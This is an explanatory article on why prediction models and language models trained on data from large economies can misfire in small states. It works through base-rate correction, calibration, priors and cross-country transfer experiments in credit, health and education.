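# When patterns learned in large economies misfire in small or unusual ones

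## Small states and the models they import

A predictive model is software that uses facts about a person, firm or place to estimate something, such as the chance of a heart attack or a missed loan payment. A developer fits the model to many past cases with known outcomes, and other organisations then apply it to their own cases. Hospitals use such models to choose whom to treat, and banks use them to choose whom to lend to. Language models, which generate text from patterns in a very large amount of writing, are now used for some of the same tasks. Most of the past cases, and most of the writing, come from a few large countries that keep a lot of data.

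The *deployer* of a model is the organisation that puts it to use, usually a separate party from the developer. If the deployer works in a country whose economy, diseases or institutions differ from those of the countries that supplied the training data, a pattern that held in those countries can be wrong there, and no error message will appear. Small states are especially exposed because they tend to differ from large economies in several ways at once and have few local cases for checking the results.

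### What counts as a small state

The usual population cut-off for a small state is 1.5 million. The World Bank's *Small States* (2023) uses it, as does the Commonwealth, an association of 56 countries with mostly British colonial ties. The Commonwealth's book series *Small States Matters* also includes five larger countries, Botswana, Jamaica, Lesotho, Namibia and Papua New Guinea, because they share many characteristics with other small states. The World Bank's *Small States Update* (2025) announced that the Bank would apply the term to all 50 members of its Small States Forum, including ten that exceed the cut-off.

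Organisations define small states differently. The United Nations list of small island developing states includes the Dominican Republic and Haiti, which has 11.5 million people. In a side-by-side table from the World Bank (2024), landlocked Bhutan is a small state and the Dominican Republic is not. The widest grouping is the Forum of Small States, which Singapore helped to set up in New York in 1992. The *AI Playbook for Small States* (2024), published by Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority with contributions from Switzerland and other countries, gives the Forum's membership as 108. For a model's behaviour, the exact definition matters little compared with the structure that small countries tend to share.

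### How their economies and institutions differ

A small home market cannot support many industries, so production concentrates in a few. According to the World Bank, in small states that depend on tourism or commodities, about a quarter of output comes from one sector and about two fifths from two. Tourist spending was equivalent to 18% of economic activity on average before the pandemic. Food and fuel imports typically equal about a sixth of GDP in small states, according to the UK government's *Small Island Developing States Vulnerability Note*. Remittances, the money that workers abroad send home, reach half of GDP in Tonga and exceed a fifth in Samoa, Comoros, Haiti, Jamaica and Vanuatu.

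A lender's model trained on payslips may give the wrong credit score to a household that lives on money sent by a daughter in Auckland. Incomes on a tourist island also fall together. In 2020 output in small states shrank by more than 11%, seven times the fall in other emerging and developing economies. A hotel worker who missed loan payments that year may have done so because visitors had stopped coming, not because the worker had become more reckless.

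Single disasters do the same on a larger scale. According to the UK government, Hurricane Maria caused damage worth 225% of Dominica's GDP in 2017 and directly affected 80% of the population. *Jobs at the heart of the new playbook for Pacific small states* (Vincelette, Jaramillo and Suri, 2026) reports that the 2024 Vanuatu earthquake affected nearly 80,000 people, about a quarter of the country. One such event can dominate ten years of local records, and a model trained only on ten quiet years has no data on events like it.

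Small states also have few institutions, including banks and hospitals. In Saint Lucia, the three largest banks held all bank assets in 2018, compared with a world average of 65%, according to The Global Economy's *Saint Lucia* entry. Whom one bank or hospital accepts and what it records can therefore shape most of a country's data on a subject, and a model it adopts can reach a large share of the population. Disease patterns can also be unusual, since a small population may have its own mix of ancestry, diet and infection, so researchers have checked whether imported heart-risk calculators work for Caribbean patients.

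Small states are not all poor. The World Bank classed 24% of them as high-income in 2022 and none as low-income, and its *Small States Forum Members* (2023) include Iceland, Malta, Estonia and Qatar. Estonia is on its third national AI strategy and trains a tenth of its public employees each year, according to IMDA. But small island states are consistently more vulnerable than other countries at similar incomes, according to the UK government's *UK Small Island Developing States Strategy 2026–2030* (2026).

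An imported model will also go wrong in a large country whose diseases or borrowing habits differ from those in the training data, but in a small country, evidence of the error builds up more slowly.

### How thin the local data are

*The silent barrier* (Hambleton and Jeyaseelan, 2024), a study from the University of the West Indies, measures the shortage of data in small island developing states. The UN lists 57 of them, including territories such as Guam and Bermuda, but six were missing entirely from the World Bank's databases. The study compares the other 51 with 159 countries on three measures, each scored from 0 to 100. The first is the World Bank's index of statistical capacity, which rates how well a country produces and uses official figures. The second is the share of 221 indicators for the UN's Sustainable Development Goals (SDGs) that have data, and the third is the equivalent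 share for more than 900 indicators on gender.

| Measure | Island states, median 2022 | Other regions, medians | Predicted for 100,000 people | Predicted for 5 million people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Statistical capacity | 55.3 | 59.1 to 92.9 | 55.2 | 68.1 |
| SDG indicators with data | 64.2% | 71% to 87% | 62.4% | 76.1% |
| Gender indicators with data | 34.5% | 58% to 68% | 30.7% | 55.2% |

The predictions come from regressions on the natural logarithm of population. Statistical capacity rises by 3.3 points for each unit of the logarithm, or about 2.3 points for each doubling of population. The fit is loose for any single country. At 100,000 people, the 95% interval runs from 47.8 to 62.5. Low income does not explain the gap, since three quarters of the island states are upper-middle or high income and their capacity is about level with Sub-Saharan Africa's.

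The study understates the shortage in some ways. It counted an indicator as available if a single figure existed anywhere in a five-year window. Sixteen of the 51 states published too little for the World Bank to compute a capacity score in 2022, and they are unlikely to be the strongest ones. Hambleton and Jeyaseelan also note that international bodies often group the Caribbean with Latin America, where the median for SDG data is 87%, compared with 54% for the Caribbean island states alone. Averages weighted by population barely reflect these islands.

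However, these measures cover official statistics, not a bank's loan files. Singapore, also on the UN's island list, has an SDG score of 64.1%, almost exactly the island median, although its banks and hospitals have plenty of records. Bermuda, a rich territory, scores 27.1%. Territories score 35.8 points below sovereign island states, perhaps partly because some of their figures are included in the parent country's. The study is best read as a measure of the public data an outsider could find before selling a model to one of these places.

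A small population limits how many cases a country can learn from, however good its records are. If an illness strikes two people in every thousand each year, a country of 100 million has 200,000 new cases annually. A country of 100,000 has 200, and Tuvalu, with 11,000 people, has about 22. Dividing those 22 cases by age and sex leaves some groups empty.

### Why deployers import

With so few outcomes, a hospital or bank often cannot train its own model. It may also lack the staff to do so. Shareef (2026), in *The Amplified Sovereignty Paradox*, reports that many small-island data-protection or digital regulators have between one and five specialist staff. Shareef, a former minister of state in the Maldives, reviewed 14 national strategies and consulted practitioners in the Maldives, Tonga and Papua New Guinea, so the range is an informed estimate. Ramlal (2025), in *Integrating Caribbean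 realities into global AI safety policies*, writes that the Caribbean trains professionals and then loses them to places with better pay and equipment. Ramlal adds that foreign companies and laboratories often control the data they collect in the region, so local developers may be unable to use even the records that exist.

The governments that answered IMDA named much the same obstacles: money, small home markets, data and expertise. The United Nations Development Programme (UNDP, 2026) drew on 21 national assessments of digital readiness and added narrow vendor markets to the list. Shareef writes in *The real test of AI governance isn't in Brussels* that a state seeking a digital identity system may find two credible suppliers where a large country would find 20, and that the contract is too small for the supplier to care much about losing it. Such a state has little power to demand a local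 version or a local test.

Small states tend to import a product's approval along with the product. Shareef notes that a regulator with three staff cannot meaningfully audit a neural network without help. The practical alternative is to trust clearance from a larger jurisdiction, whose reviewers will have looked at evidence about their own population. Something similar happens with language models. Early users, most of them in richer countries, report answers they find harmful or inaccurate, and developers adjust their filters in response. According to UNDP's *Closing the AI equity gap*, later adopters then receive a system that other people's complaints have already shaped.

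Importing can still be the right decision. Shareef describes a minister who must choose between a foreign cyclone model that nobody in the country can inspect and no early-warning system at all. Even a flawed forecast may save lives there. Any imported model should be compared with what the deployer would otherwise do, which may be guesswork or nothing. But often nobody has the job of making that comparison. UNDP's *Small States, Big Signals* (2026), which draws on work with eleven countries and territories, reports that many of the most consequential decisions about AI are made through procurement offices, vendor contracts and software updates. A purchasing officer may unknowingly decide whether a pattern from one economy will be used to make decisions in another.

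### The vocabulary of prediction

A forecaster who trained in a rainy city and then moves to a dry island can illustrate the terms needed for such a comparison. The *base rate* is the share of a population that has the outcome. Here it is the share of days that are wet, say one in two in the city and one in ten on the island. A *prior* is a model's assumption about a case before any local evidence, based on its training data. On the first morning on the island, before looking at the sky, the forecaster still has a prior for rain of one in two.

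In statistics, *discrimination* is how well a model ranks cases that have the outcome above those that do not. A forecaster with good discrimination gives wet days higher chances of rain than dry ones. The usual measure is the *AUC* (area under the curve), the probability that a randomly chosen wet day had a higher forecast chance of rain than a randomly chosen dry day. A value of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

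*Calibration* is the match between predicted risks and observed frequencies. It should rain on about one in ten of the days with a 10% forecast. A forecaster whose figures are all twice as high as they should be has poor calibration but the same AUC as one whose figures are correct, because AUC depends only on the order of the forecasts. The error matters when people act on the forecasts. A *threshold* is the score above which a system triggers an action. For example, a person might carry an umbrella whenever the forecast passes 30%. If the forecasts are inflated, that person will carry the umbrella on many dry days.

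*External validation* tests a model on people from a place or time not used to build it. A small state could do this by comparing an imported model's predictions with local outcomes over a trial period before relying on them. The test would still be necessary if the model had a high AUC in the large economy where it was built.

### Harm while working as designed

A model can cause harm even when it meets its specification. This is *harm while working as designed*, and its two forms need different remedies.

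An imported model can fail because the pattern it learned is false in the new place. Suppose a credit model learned, correctly, that people who change employers three times in two years default more often. On an island where hotels hire by the season, reliable workers routinely change employers that often. The software works as specified, but the bank turns away good customers. The bank loses from this too, so it has some reason to look for the error, and local repayment records could reveal it. The same concern applies to Jamaica's imported credit score.

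In the other form, the pattern holds and serves the operator but harms other people. Banking offers an example that doesn't involve AI. Local banks send and receive money across borders through foreign banks, called correspondent banks. Trade Finance Global, a trade publication, describes "de-risking", in which international banks cut off clients, or whole categories of client, that they regard as high risk. Strict rules against money laundering push banks towards this, and small Pacific markets earn them little. Kiribati lost 40.7% of its correspondent links between 2011 and 2022, and the Cook Islands lost 77.5%. A bank that leaves may have judged its own costs and revenues correctly, but its decision hurts families who live on remittances and shops that import their stock. An Asian Development Bank official told Komai (2026) that the World Bank is now preparing fallback arrangements for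 markets that commercial banks abandon.

If a bank automated that judgement, more local data would not prevent the harm, because the prediction was already correct. The bank's accuracy figures would look good, and the damage would be found only if somebody counted the losses of people outside the bank. Both forms can also occur in a single system. A lender that wrongly refuses a borrower never learns that the borrower would have repaid, so the lender's books also leave out part of the cost of a false pattern.

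## What theory says: how a correct pattern becomes a wrong one

A model's *features* are the facts it uses about each case. For a loan, they might be the borrower's income, age and job history, and the outcome is default or repayment. The *joint distribution* is how often each combination of features and outcome occurs in a population. If the same software predicts well in a large economy and badly on an island, the two places have different joint distributions, and the remedy depends on which part differs.

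The joint distribution of borrower characteristics and defaults can be split in two ways. The first combines the overall default rate with what defaulters and repayers look like. The second combines the mix of borrowers with how often each kind defaults. Discrimination depends on what defaulters and repayers look like, because AUC compares a random defaulter with a random repayer and ignores how many there are of each. Calibration depends on how often each kind of borrower defaults.

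In *A causal viewpoint on prediction model performance under changes in case-mix*, van Amsterdam (2024) proved that if only the base rate changes, a model's AUC stays the same but the model is no longer calibrated. The paper also proves that if only the mix of people changes, a perfectly calibrated model stays calibrated, but its AUC usually changes.

### Four ways two places can differ

| What differs | Discrimination | Calibration | Repair |
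|---|---|---|---|
| Base rate only | Unchanged | Suffers | Adjust the odds to the local base rate |
| Mix of people only | Rises or falls | Holds for kinds of people the training data covered well | Often none; otherwise data on the missing groups |
| Relation between feature and outcome | Usually suffers | Suffers | Refit the affected part on local outcomes |
| Meaning of a variable or label | Can suffer | Can suffer | Match the definitions or relabel the records |

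A pure difference in base rate is most plausible in diagnosis, where the disease causes the features. Pneumonia raises a patient's temperature whether it is rare or common in the area. Van Amsterdam simulated a diagnostic model in three settings, where a fifth, a third and half of the patients were ill. The AUC was the same in all three, but a model fitted in one setting gave wrong probabilities in the others. Such an error can be large. In *Against reflexive recalibration*, Swaminathan, Srivastava and colleagues (2025) imagine a heart-attack model that gives every patient a risk 20 times too low. A patient whose true risk is 40% is told it is 2% and goes without preventive treatment.

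The mix of people matters most when the features help cause the outcome, as age and diabetes help cause heart disease. If a heart disease model built in general practice is used in a diabetes clinic, two people of the same age who both have diabetes should face about the same risk in either place, so the predictions stay calibrated. But everyone in the clinic has diabetes, so that feature no longer helps the model tell higher-risk patients from lower-risk ones, and its discrimination, measured by AUC, falls. This fall doesn't mean the model has learned anything false.

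Castro, Walker and Glocker (2019), in *Causality matters in medical imaging*, point out that this reassurance applies only to kinds of people who appear in the training data. A model trained on data with no households living on remittances can only extrapolate to them. Calibration can also fail if the places differ in something the model leaves out, such as diet.

A change in the relation between feature and outcome is more serious. For the seasonal hotel workers, a change of employer means the same as before, but it no longer signals risk. *Binary Quantification and Dataset Shift* (2023) calls this the hardest kind of change for any learning method, since nothing in the training data reveals the new relation. Adjusting the model's overall level will not fix the problem. Swaminathan and colleagues cite two dementia models that underestimated low risks and overestimated high ones even after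 researchers had reset that level. The researchers attributed this to the models having been developed on a younger population, because the links between dementia and both body weight and cholesterol vary with age.

Finally, the same column heading can mean different things in different datasets. Researchers running a prostate-cancer trial ask every participant about family history and record even a mild case in a distant relative. A busy clinic may note only an aggressive cancer in a close relative. "Family history: yes" therefore indicates a higher risk in the clinic's records than in the trial's. *Impact of predictor measurement heterogeneity across settings* (Luijken, Groenwold and colleagues, 2019) also lists laboratory tests from different manufacturers among the reasons a model's performance can drop.

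Labels also vary. One bank may count a loan as defaulted after 30 days and another after 90. If a model trained on one bank's records is checked against the other's, its predictions are compared with a different event from the one it learned to predict, so a sound model may fail the check and an unsound one may pass. Castro and colleagues see no general mathematical fix for inconsistent labels, so someone may have to relabel the records.

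Real places usually differ in several of these ways at once, so the proofs describe ideal cases. Van Amsterdam looked for the predicted patterns in a published review of heart-disease models. If diagnostic settings differ mostly in base rates and prognostic settings mostly in the mix of people, AUC should change more between studies of prognostic models. The variance of the relative change in AUC was about eight times as large for prognostic models as for diagnostic ones. But only 16 of the 1,170 validation studies concerned diagnostic models, and the review had no calibration figures, so the theory's predictions about calibration went untested.

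### Correcting for a different base rate

When only the base rate differs, a deployer can repair calibration with one local number and no individual outcomes. The calculation uses *odds*, the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. A probability of 10% is odds of 0.10 ÷ 0.90, or 0.111. By Bayes' rule, for a person with a given set of features,

odds of the outcome = (frequency of those features among people with the outcome ÷ their frequency among people without it) × base-rate odds

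The part in brackets describes what the two groups look like, which by assumption is the same in both places. Writing the equation once for each place and dividing one by the other cancels the brackets:

new odds = old odds × (new base-rate odds ÷ old base-rate odds)

A credit model might be built in a country where 5% of borrowers default and then used on an island where 15% do. The overall odds of default are 0.0526 in the country and 0.176 on the island, which is 3.35 times as high. A borrower the model scores at 10% has odds of 0.111. Multiplying by 3.35 adjusts those odds to 0.373 for the island, which is a probability of 0.373 ÷ 1.373, or about 27%.

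Counting borrowers gives the same answer. Of 100 borrowers who score 10% in the large country, 10 default and 90 repay. On the island, defaulters are three times as common and repayers are 85/95 as common, so the matching group has 30 defaulters and about 80.5 repayers. Its default rate is 30 out of 110.5, or 27%.

This formula is popular in credit risk, according to *Recalibrating Binary Probabilistic Classifiers* (Tasche, 2025). The formula turns a score of 40% into 69%, whereas tripling it would give an impossible 120%. The formula also keeps borrowers in the same order, so AUC doesn't change. The old base rate in the formula has to come from the training data, and it may differ from the rate in the developer's country. Developers of many medical scores deliberately train on a more even balance of sick and healthy people than doctors will see, as Flores, Smith and colleagues (2025) note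 in *Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities*.

The formula is valid only if defaulters on the island look like defaulters in the large country, and the same is true of repayers. That assumption fails if the island's default rate is 15% because more of its borrowers have low incomes and heavy debts. The model already gives those borrowers high scores, so its average score on the island may be close to 15% without any correction. Applying the formula would count the effect of their incomes and debts twice.

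Adjusting a model for the local base rate can even move its predictions in the wrong direction. *Validation of a prediction model for postpartum hospital use in geographic contexts* (Glazer, Lindley and colleagues, 2026) applied a New York City model, which predicts hospital visits in the 30 days after childbirth, to South Carolina and Florida. The AUC barely changed, from 0.69 to 0.68 and 0.69, but the predicted risks were too high, even though the paper reports that such visits were more common in both states than in New York. Someone who knew only the base rates would have raised the predictions further. The team instead fitted a new intercept, the constant that sets a model's overall level, to outcomes from hundreds of thousands of local births. This largely corrected the calibration and left the AUC unchanged.

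A deployer can catch some of these failures before any outcomes arrive by checking whether the corrected scores average to the new base rate, as they must if the assumption holds. In Tasche's example, the default rate rises from 1% to 5% and the spread of scores changes a great deal. The corrected scores average 6%, and the AUC they imply jumps from 0.80 to 0.93, although the model uses no new information. A matching average would not prove the correction right, because seven other methods in the same example hit or nearly hit 5% but still gave different risk estimates for individual borrowers.

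Swaminathan and colleagues object more broadly to adjusting a model before anyone knows why it is wrong. They describe a hospital that recalibrates a cancer model because its pathologists grade tumours differently from those at the hospital that supplied the data. If its pathologists soon adopt the other hospital's method, the recalibration will make the model worse. The objection is especially strong in a small state, where talking to a pathologist may reveal more than several years of sparse data. Swaminathan and colleagues concede, though, that finding causes takes expertise and good records, and small states are often short of both.

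### A fixed threshold at two base rates

Many systems give staff an alarm instead of a probability. The alarm's *sensitivity* is the share of people with the disease who set it off, and its *specificity* is the share of people without the disease who don't. Suppose both are 90%, and a ministry screens 10,000 people.

A health service screens 10,000 people with a test that has 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity. If 10% of them have the disease, the test finds 900 of the 1,000 sick people and wrongly flags 900 of the 9,000 healthy ones, so half of the alarms are right. If only 0.5% have the disease, the same test finds 45 of 50 sick people and wrongly flags 995 of 9,950 healthy ones. About 4% of the alarms are then right, and the health service must follow up about 23 people to find one case. A high base rate brings the opposite problem, since the test misses 100 sick people in the first population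 and only five in the second.

The deployer can move the threshold. Suppose the bank on the island wants to refuse anyone whose true risk is above 10%. Inverting the base-rate formula gives a cutoff of about 3.2% on the uncorrected score. If the bank keeps the imported threshold of 10%, it will lend to people whose true risk is as high as 27%. Flores and colleagues add that for a single yes-or-no decision, a model only needs to put people on the correct side of the threshold. A deployer with few cases can therefore concentrate its checks on scores near the threshold.

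The screening example assumes that a test's sensitivity and specificity are the same in both populations, but often they differ. Most diseases vary in severity, and a test makes most of its mistakes on borderline cases. Usher-Smith, Sharp and Griffin (2016), in *The spectrum effect in tests for risk prediction, screening, and diagnosis*, explain that a test from a high-prevalence setting will typically have lower sensitivity and higher specificity where the disease is rarer. They cite a review of 23 meta-analyses in which about a third showed a significant link between prevalence and either sensitivity or specificity. If sensitivity fell to 80% and specificity rose to 95% in the low-prevalence population above, about 7% of alarms would be right instead of 4%, still far below the 50% in the other population.

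The choice of patients in the original study can matter as much as the base rate, and a ministry that corrects only for prevalence would miss its effect. Usher-Smith and colleagues describe a doctor with two reports on the same test for bacterial infection. One compared hospital patients who clearly had an infection with patients from an orthopaedic clinic, and found that sensitivity and specificity were both 97%. The other tested the general population and found a sensitivity of 72% and a specificity of 92%. In a practice where 10% of patients with symptoms have a bacterial infection, a patient who tests positive has a 78% chance of infection by the first report's figures and a 50% chance by the second's.

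### Why pooled data leave a small country almost no influence

Including small states in the training data may not fix the problem. An ordinary fitting procedure minimises the total error over all cases, so a country counts in proportion to the cases it supplies. Adding 500 loans from an island with a 15% default rate to a million loans from large economies with a 5% rate raises the pooled default rate only from 5% to 5.005%. The island's loans have similarly little influence on what the model learns about job changes or remittances. Getting the island badly wrong adds almost nothing to the total error, so the developer's accuracy figures will still look excellent.

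The developer could include the country as a feature, so that the model can learn separate patterns for the island, but those patterns would rest on 500 loans and about 75 defaults. Developers usually add a penalty that shrinks weakly supported patterns towards zero, to stop a model from learning chance patterns, and this would also shrink many of the island's distinctive patterns. Counting each island loan 2,000 times would give the island equal weight, but it would also amplify chance patterns in those 500 loans. Adding data from a different source can even make a model worse, which *Is Exchangeability better than I.I.D to handle Data Distribution Shifts* (2025), a paper on medical images, describes as a "data addition dilemma".

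A model that is accurate on average across many places can still be wrong in a new one. *External validation of clinical prediction models using big datasets from e-health records* (Riley, Ensor and colleagues, 2016) describes a model for diagnosing blood clots in the deep veins, tested in 12 studies with 10,014 patients. On average, the model predicted 1.02 cases for every case that occurred, but the 95% range for a new population was 0.38 to 2.72. A health ministry that adopted the model because of its average could predict less than half the true number of cases, or more than double it.

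### Combining a prior with local data

A deployer can also combine an estimate from the large economies with one from its own records. The usual method weights each estimate by its *precision*, which is one divided by the variance. The variance is the square of the standard deviation, which measures how far an estimate is likely to be from the truth.

estimate = (prior mean × prior precision + local rate × local precision) ÷ (prior precision + local precision)

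Suppose the prior default rate is 5%, with a standard deviation of 2 percentage points. Its precision is 1 ÷ 0.02², or 2,500. The observed rate on the island is 15%, from 100 loans. The variance of an observed rate is roughly rate × (1 − rate) ÷ number of loans, which here is 0.001275, so the precision is 784. The local rate gets 784 ÷ 3,284 of the weight, or 24%, and the estimate is 7.4%.

| Local loans | Weight on the local rate | Estimate | Estimate from an exact count |
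|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 24% | 7.4% | 9.6% |
| 1,000 | 76% | 12.6% | 13.9% |
| 10,000 | 97% | 14.7% | 14.9% |

The last column uses a more exact method, which treats the prior as about 118 earlier loans with six defaults and adds the local loans to them. Its estimate rises faster because the simpler formula calculates the noise in the local data at the observed rate of 15%, where noise is greater than at 5%, and so gives those data less weight. With either method, the estimate is still well below 15% after 100 loans.

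This caution is useful for a typical country. If the true rate is 5%, bad luck could easily produce nine defaults in 100 loans, and the simple formula would pull the estimate back from 9% to 6.3%. For an atypical country, the same pull is an error. The formula gives local data as much weight as the prior only after about 319 loans. A lender that makes 50 loans a year would need more than six years to reach that number, and the economy might have changed by then. A large atypical country would reach it within days.

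The width of the prior matters as much as its centre. A rate of 15% is five standard deviations from 5%, so under this prior a country like the island is next to impossible. If the standard deviation of 2 points came from differences among large economies, it is a poor guide to how far a tourist island's rate can differ from theirs. Increasing it to 5 points raises the estimate based on 100 loans to 11.6%.

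A careful analyst would also notice that the data contradict the prior. If the true default rate were 5%, 100 loans would produce 15 or more defaults less than once in a thousand times. Even a small lender can therefore detect a gap this large in its overall default rate, if someone checks. Three defaults in 20 loans would be only weak evidence of a gap, and a change in what one feature predicts for one group of borrowers can go unnoticed for much longer.

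### When a local model does worse

This may suggest that small states should build their own models. *A roadmap to fair and trustworthy prediction model validation in healthcare* (Ning, Volovici and colleagues, 2023) recommends a similar approach, which is to reuse the methods behind a good foreign model but fit a new model to local data. Its example is a German score that predicts whether a patient's heart will start beating again after a cardiac arrest outside hospital. Hearts restarted in 43.8% of the German cases and 8.2% of cases in a Pan-Asian study. Researchers updated the score's constant to allow for the lower rate, but the two datasets also classified the locations of arrests differently. A later score built on the Asian data performed better.

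A country with 100 cases cannot draw on data from across Asia, as those researchers could. If 15 of a lender's 100 loans default, that is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 8% to 22%. A borrowed figure of 5% will have a smaller typical error than the lender's own observed rate whenever the true rate is between about 3.2% and 7.7%. With 1,000 loans, that range narrows to between 4.4% and 5.7%. A full local model with ten features would be harder to estimate than this single rate, because it would have to estimate ten effects from 15 defaults, and many of the patterns it found would be due to chance.

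The American childbirth study suggests that a complete refit adds little when the original model already ranks people reasonably well. Even with 183,836 births in South Carolina, re-estimating every effect raised the AUC only from 0.68 to 0.69, while the new intercept alone had removed most of the calibration error. If the relation between features and outcome is broadly the same, a small state should probably keep the imported model and use its few cases to reset the overall level. If the relation itself has changed, as with the seasonal hotel workers, the bank would still refuse the wrong people after resetting the intercept. Telling these two situations apart requires evidence of how much error results from using a model in a different country, which researchers can measure by training it in one country and testing it in another.

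## What experiments show when a model is trained in one country and tested in another

To measure how much error comes from moving a model to a new country, researchers need the same input data and the same outcome from several countries. They train a model on one country, or on all but one, and test it on a country they left out. This is harder than the usual test, which sets aside a random share of the pooled records, so every country also appears in the training data. *Do Foundation Model Embeddings Improve Cross-Country Crop Yield Generalisation?* (2026) reports both tests for models that estimate crop yields in sub-Saharan Africa. With a random split, the typical error was between 1,527 and 1,664 kilograms per hectare. With each country held out in turn, it rose to between roughly 1,850 and 1,910, and all nine models did slightly worse than always guessing the average yield in the test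 data.

A model may score poorly in another country because the patterns it learned don't hold there, or because the outcome is hard to predict there with any model. To distinguish the two, researchers also train a local model on part of that country's data and test it on the rest. The gap between the two models' scores measures how much performance is lost by training in a different country.

### An American model of school achievement

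Li, Song and colleagues (2021), in *On the limits of algorithmic prediction across the globe*, used data from the 2015 round of PISA, an international survey in which students take the same science test and answer the same questions about their homes and schools. They trained a random forest, which combines the results of many decision trees, on 4,572 students in the United States. The model used more than 200 facts about each student, such as how many books they had at home and how much they enjoyed science, to identify the top tenth of students. They then applied it to 459,842 students in 65 countries.

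The model was scored by balanced accuracy, the average of sensitivity and specificity. Guessing or flagging nobody would score 50%. The model scored 71.6% on American students outside its training data, 74% in Sweden and 50% in Indonesia. Its average across all the countries was 60.2%, so its advantage over guessing was less than half as large as in America. Accuracy fell steadily as countries' scores on the UN's Human Development Index, which combines income, health and education, fell. The correlation was 0.86, so development accounts for about three quarters of the variation in accuracy between countries.

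The relation between features and achievement changed between countries. Ambition and enjoyment of science were strong signs of a high score in the United States but weak ones in less developed countries. There, it mattered more whether a student ate dinner and could use computers for scientific simulations. Achievement in poorer countries was no harder to predict, since models trained on each country's own students were more accurate, and their accuracy had no relation to development. Base rates cannot explain the fall in accuracy, because the researchers defined the top tenth separately within each country, so the rate was 10% everywhere.

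Part of the loss may be easy to repair. In a version of the model that predicted the top half of students, sensitivity was lower and specificity higher in less developed countries. The model labelled fewer students there as high achievers, which suggests that its scores were too low for the threshold. A lower threshold would recover some accuracy, but not all of it, because AUC doesn't depend on a threshold and was also lower in these countries. The researchers also filled gaps in foreign students' answers with American medians to imitate deployment without local information, whereas a real ministry could use its own country's medians.

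The paper reports no separate results for small states. If they follow the general pattern, a rich one such as Iceland would lose little by importing the American model, while a poor one would lose a lot. Either might have too few students to train a local model as good as those in the study, which used data on about 7,000 students from the average country.

### Childhood anaemia in 16 countries

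The American model had only one source country, which was rich. In *Few-shot Cross-country Generalization of Tabular Machine Learning and Foundation Models*, Brima, Atemkeng and colleagues (2026) used many source countries, drawing on household surveys of 68,856 children under five in 16 countries, including Haiti, Mali and the Kyrgyz Republic. Their models predicted anaemia, a shortage of haemoglobin in the blood, from features that included the child's age, height and weight, the mother's education, household wealth and altitude.

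The experiments compared four types of model. Logistic regression gives each feature a fixed weight and adds up the results. XGBoost and LightGBM build a series of decision trees, each of which corrects errors left by the earlier ones. TabPFN is a neural network trained in advance on artificial tables of data. It takes real records as examples and makes predictions from them without further training.

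Averaging the paper's AUC figures over the 16 countries gives the following:

| Model type | Trained locally | Trained on the other 15 countries |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.664 | 0.633 |
| LightGBM | 0.665 | 0.621 |
| XGBoost | 0.673 | 0.626 |
| TabPFN | 0.685 | 0.630 |

TabPFN was the best model when trained and tested in the same country, but it lost the most when tested in another. Its score fell by nearly 0.06, which means it put about six more of every 100 pairs of anaemic and healthy children in the wrong order. Logistic regression lost about 0.03 and was the best imported model in ten of the 16 countries. These losses are modest, but no model was very good to begin with.

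Brima and colleagues also trained on one country at a time and tested on each of the other 15, giving 240 ordered pairs. Most AUCs fell between 0.55 and 0.72. Models trained on Ghana, Guatemala, Haiti or Bolivia worked relatively well in other countries, while those trained on Armenia or Jordan worked poorly. In some pairs, the AUC of logistic regression dropped as low as 0.40, which means it ranked healthy children above anaemic ones more often than not. The researchers think models learn more from countries where anaemia has many different causes. Missing data may also have contributed, because every record from Armenia and Jordan lacked at least one feature, but so did every record from Bolivia. If the researchers are right, a model trained in a small state with a fairly uniform population would also work poorly elsewhere, and the state's neighbours might do better to use one trained on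 many countries.

A country whose data train models that work well elsewhere can still be hard to predict. When the researchers held out Ghana, LightGBM, XGBoost and TabPFN all scored about 0.60 or less, although logistic regression nearly matched the score it got when trained on Ghana's own data. Liberia was hard for every model, including those trained on Liberian data, which scored between 0.53 and 0.61. Brima and colleagues point to malaria and inherited blood disorders, which the survey data don't directly capture. Better measurements of these conditions might solve that problem, but retraining the models would not.

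None of the 16 countries has fewer than 1.5 million people. The smallest are Gabon and The Gambia, with two to three million each. In Gabon, logistic regression did as well with foreign data as with local data (0.630 and 0.629). In The Gambia, using foreign data lowered logistic regression's score by 0.02 and LightGBM's by 0.10, so the choice of model type mattered more there than the choice between foreign and local data.

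The researchers also tested how well each type of model works when trained on very few local children. With fewer than about 200, TabPFN had the highest AUC. With the smallest samples, it beat logistic regression by 0.10 to 0.15 in Guatemala, Haiti, Malawi and The Gambia. Its training on artificial tables gives it a prior about how features and outcomes tend to be related, which helps when real cases are scarce. But these models were trained only on local children, so the test doesn't show how much adding 200 local cases would improve a model trained abroad. A health ministry in a small state would most want to know that.

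### Transfer error and transfer deterioration

AUC applies only to yes-or-no outcomes. Andrews, Fudenberg and colleagues (2023), in *The Transfer Performance of Economic Models*, define measures that also work when a model predicts an amount:

transfer error = the imported model's average error in the new place

transfer deterioration = transfer error ÷ the error of the same method when fitted to the new place

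Suppose an imported model misjudges households' monthly spending on an island by $60 on average, and the same method refitted to island data is wrong by $40. The transfer deterioration is the first error divided by the second, or 1.5. A value of 1 would mean that refitting does not reduce the error. A third measure, normalised transfer error, divides the imported model's error by the lowest error that any of the compared methods achieves when fitted to the new place.

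These ratios overstate the benefit of local fitting because the refitted model is tested on the same cases it was fitted to. With 50 cases, a flexible method can almost memorise the answers. Its error would then be close to zero and the measured deterioration enormous, even if the refitted model would do badly on the next 50 households. A small state should compute the ratio with local cases that were not used in refitting.

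Andrews and colleagues applied the measures to gambling experiments with 44 groups of subjects. Subjects stated the guaranteed sum they would accept in place of a lottery, such as an even chance of $10 or nothing. Two of the methods, expected utility and prospect theory, were economic theories with a few adjustable numbers. Prospect theory allows for the way people misjudge probabilities. The other two, a random forest and kernel regression, were "black boxes", flexible methods with no theory of choice built in.

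Within a single group, kernel regression and the random forest had slightly lower errors than both expected utility and prospect theory in 38 of the 44 cases. The researchers then trained each method on one group and tested it on another. In the worst 5% of transfers, deterioration was at least 1.30 for expected utility and 1.82 for prospect theory, compared with 5.29 for kernel regression and 6.42 for the random forest.

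A simplified example from the paper shows why. An expected-utility model and a decision tree both learn from one observation, that people place a value of $3 on an even chance of $10 or nothing. The next group is offered a lottery that pays $20 with a 10% chance and $10 otherwise, and values it at $11. The economic model predicts about $10.80 because its theory links the values people place on different lotteries. The tree predicts $3 because that is the only value in its training data.

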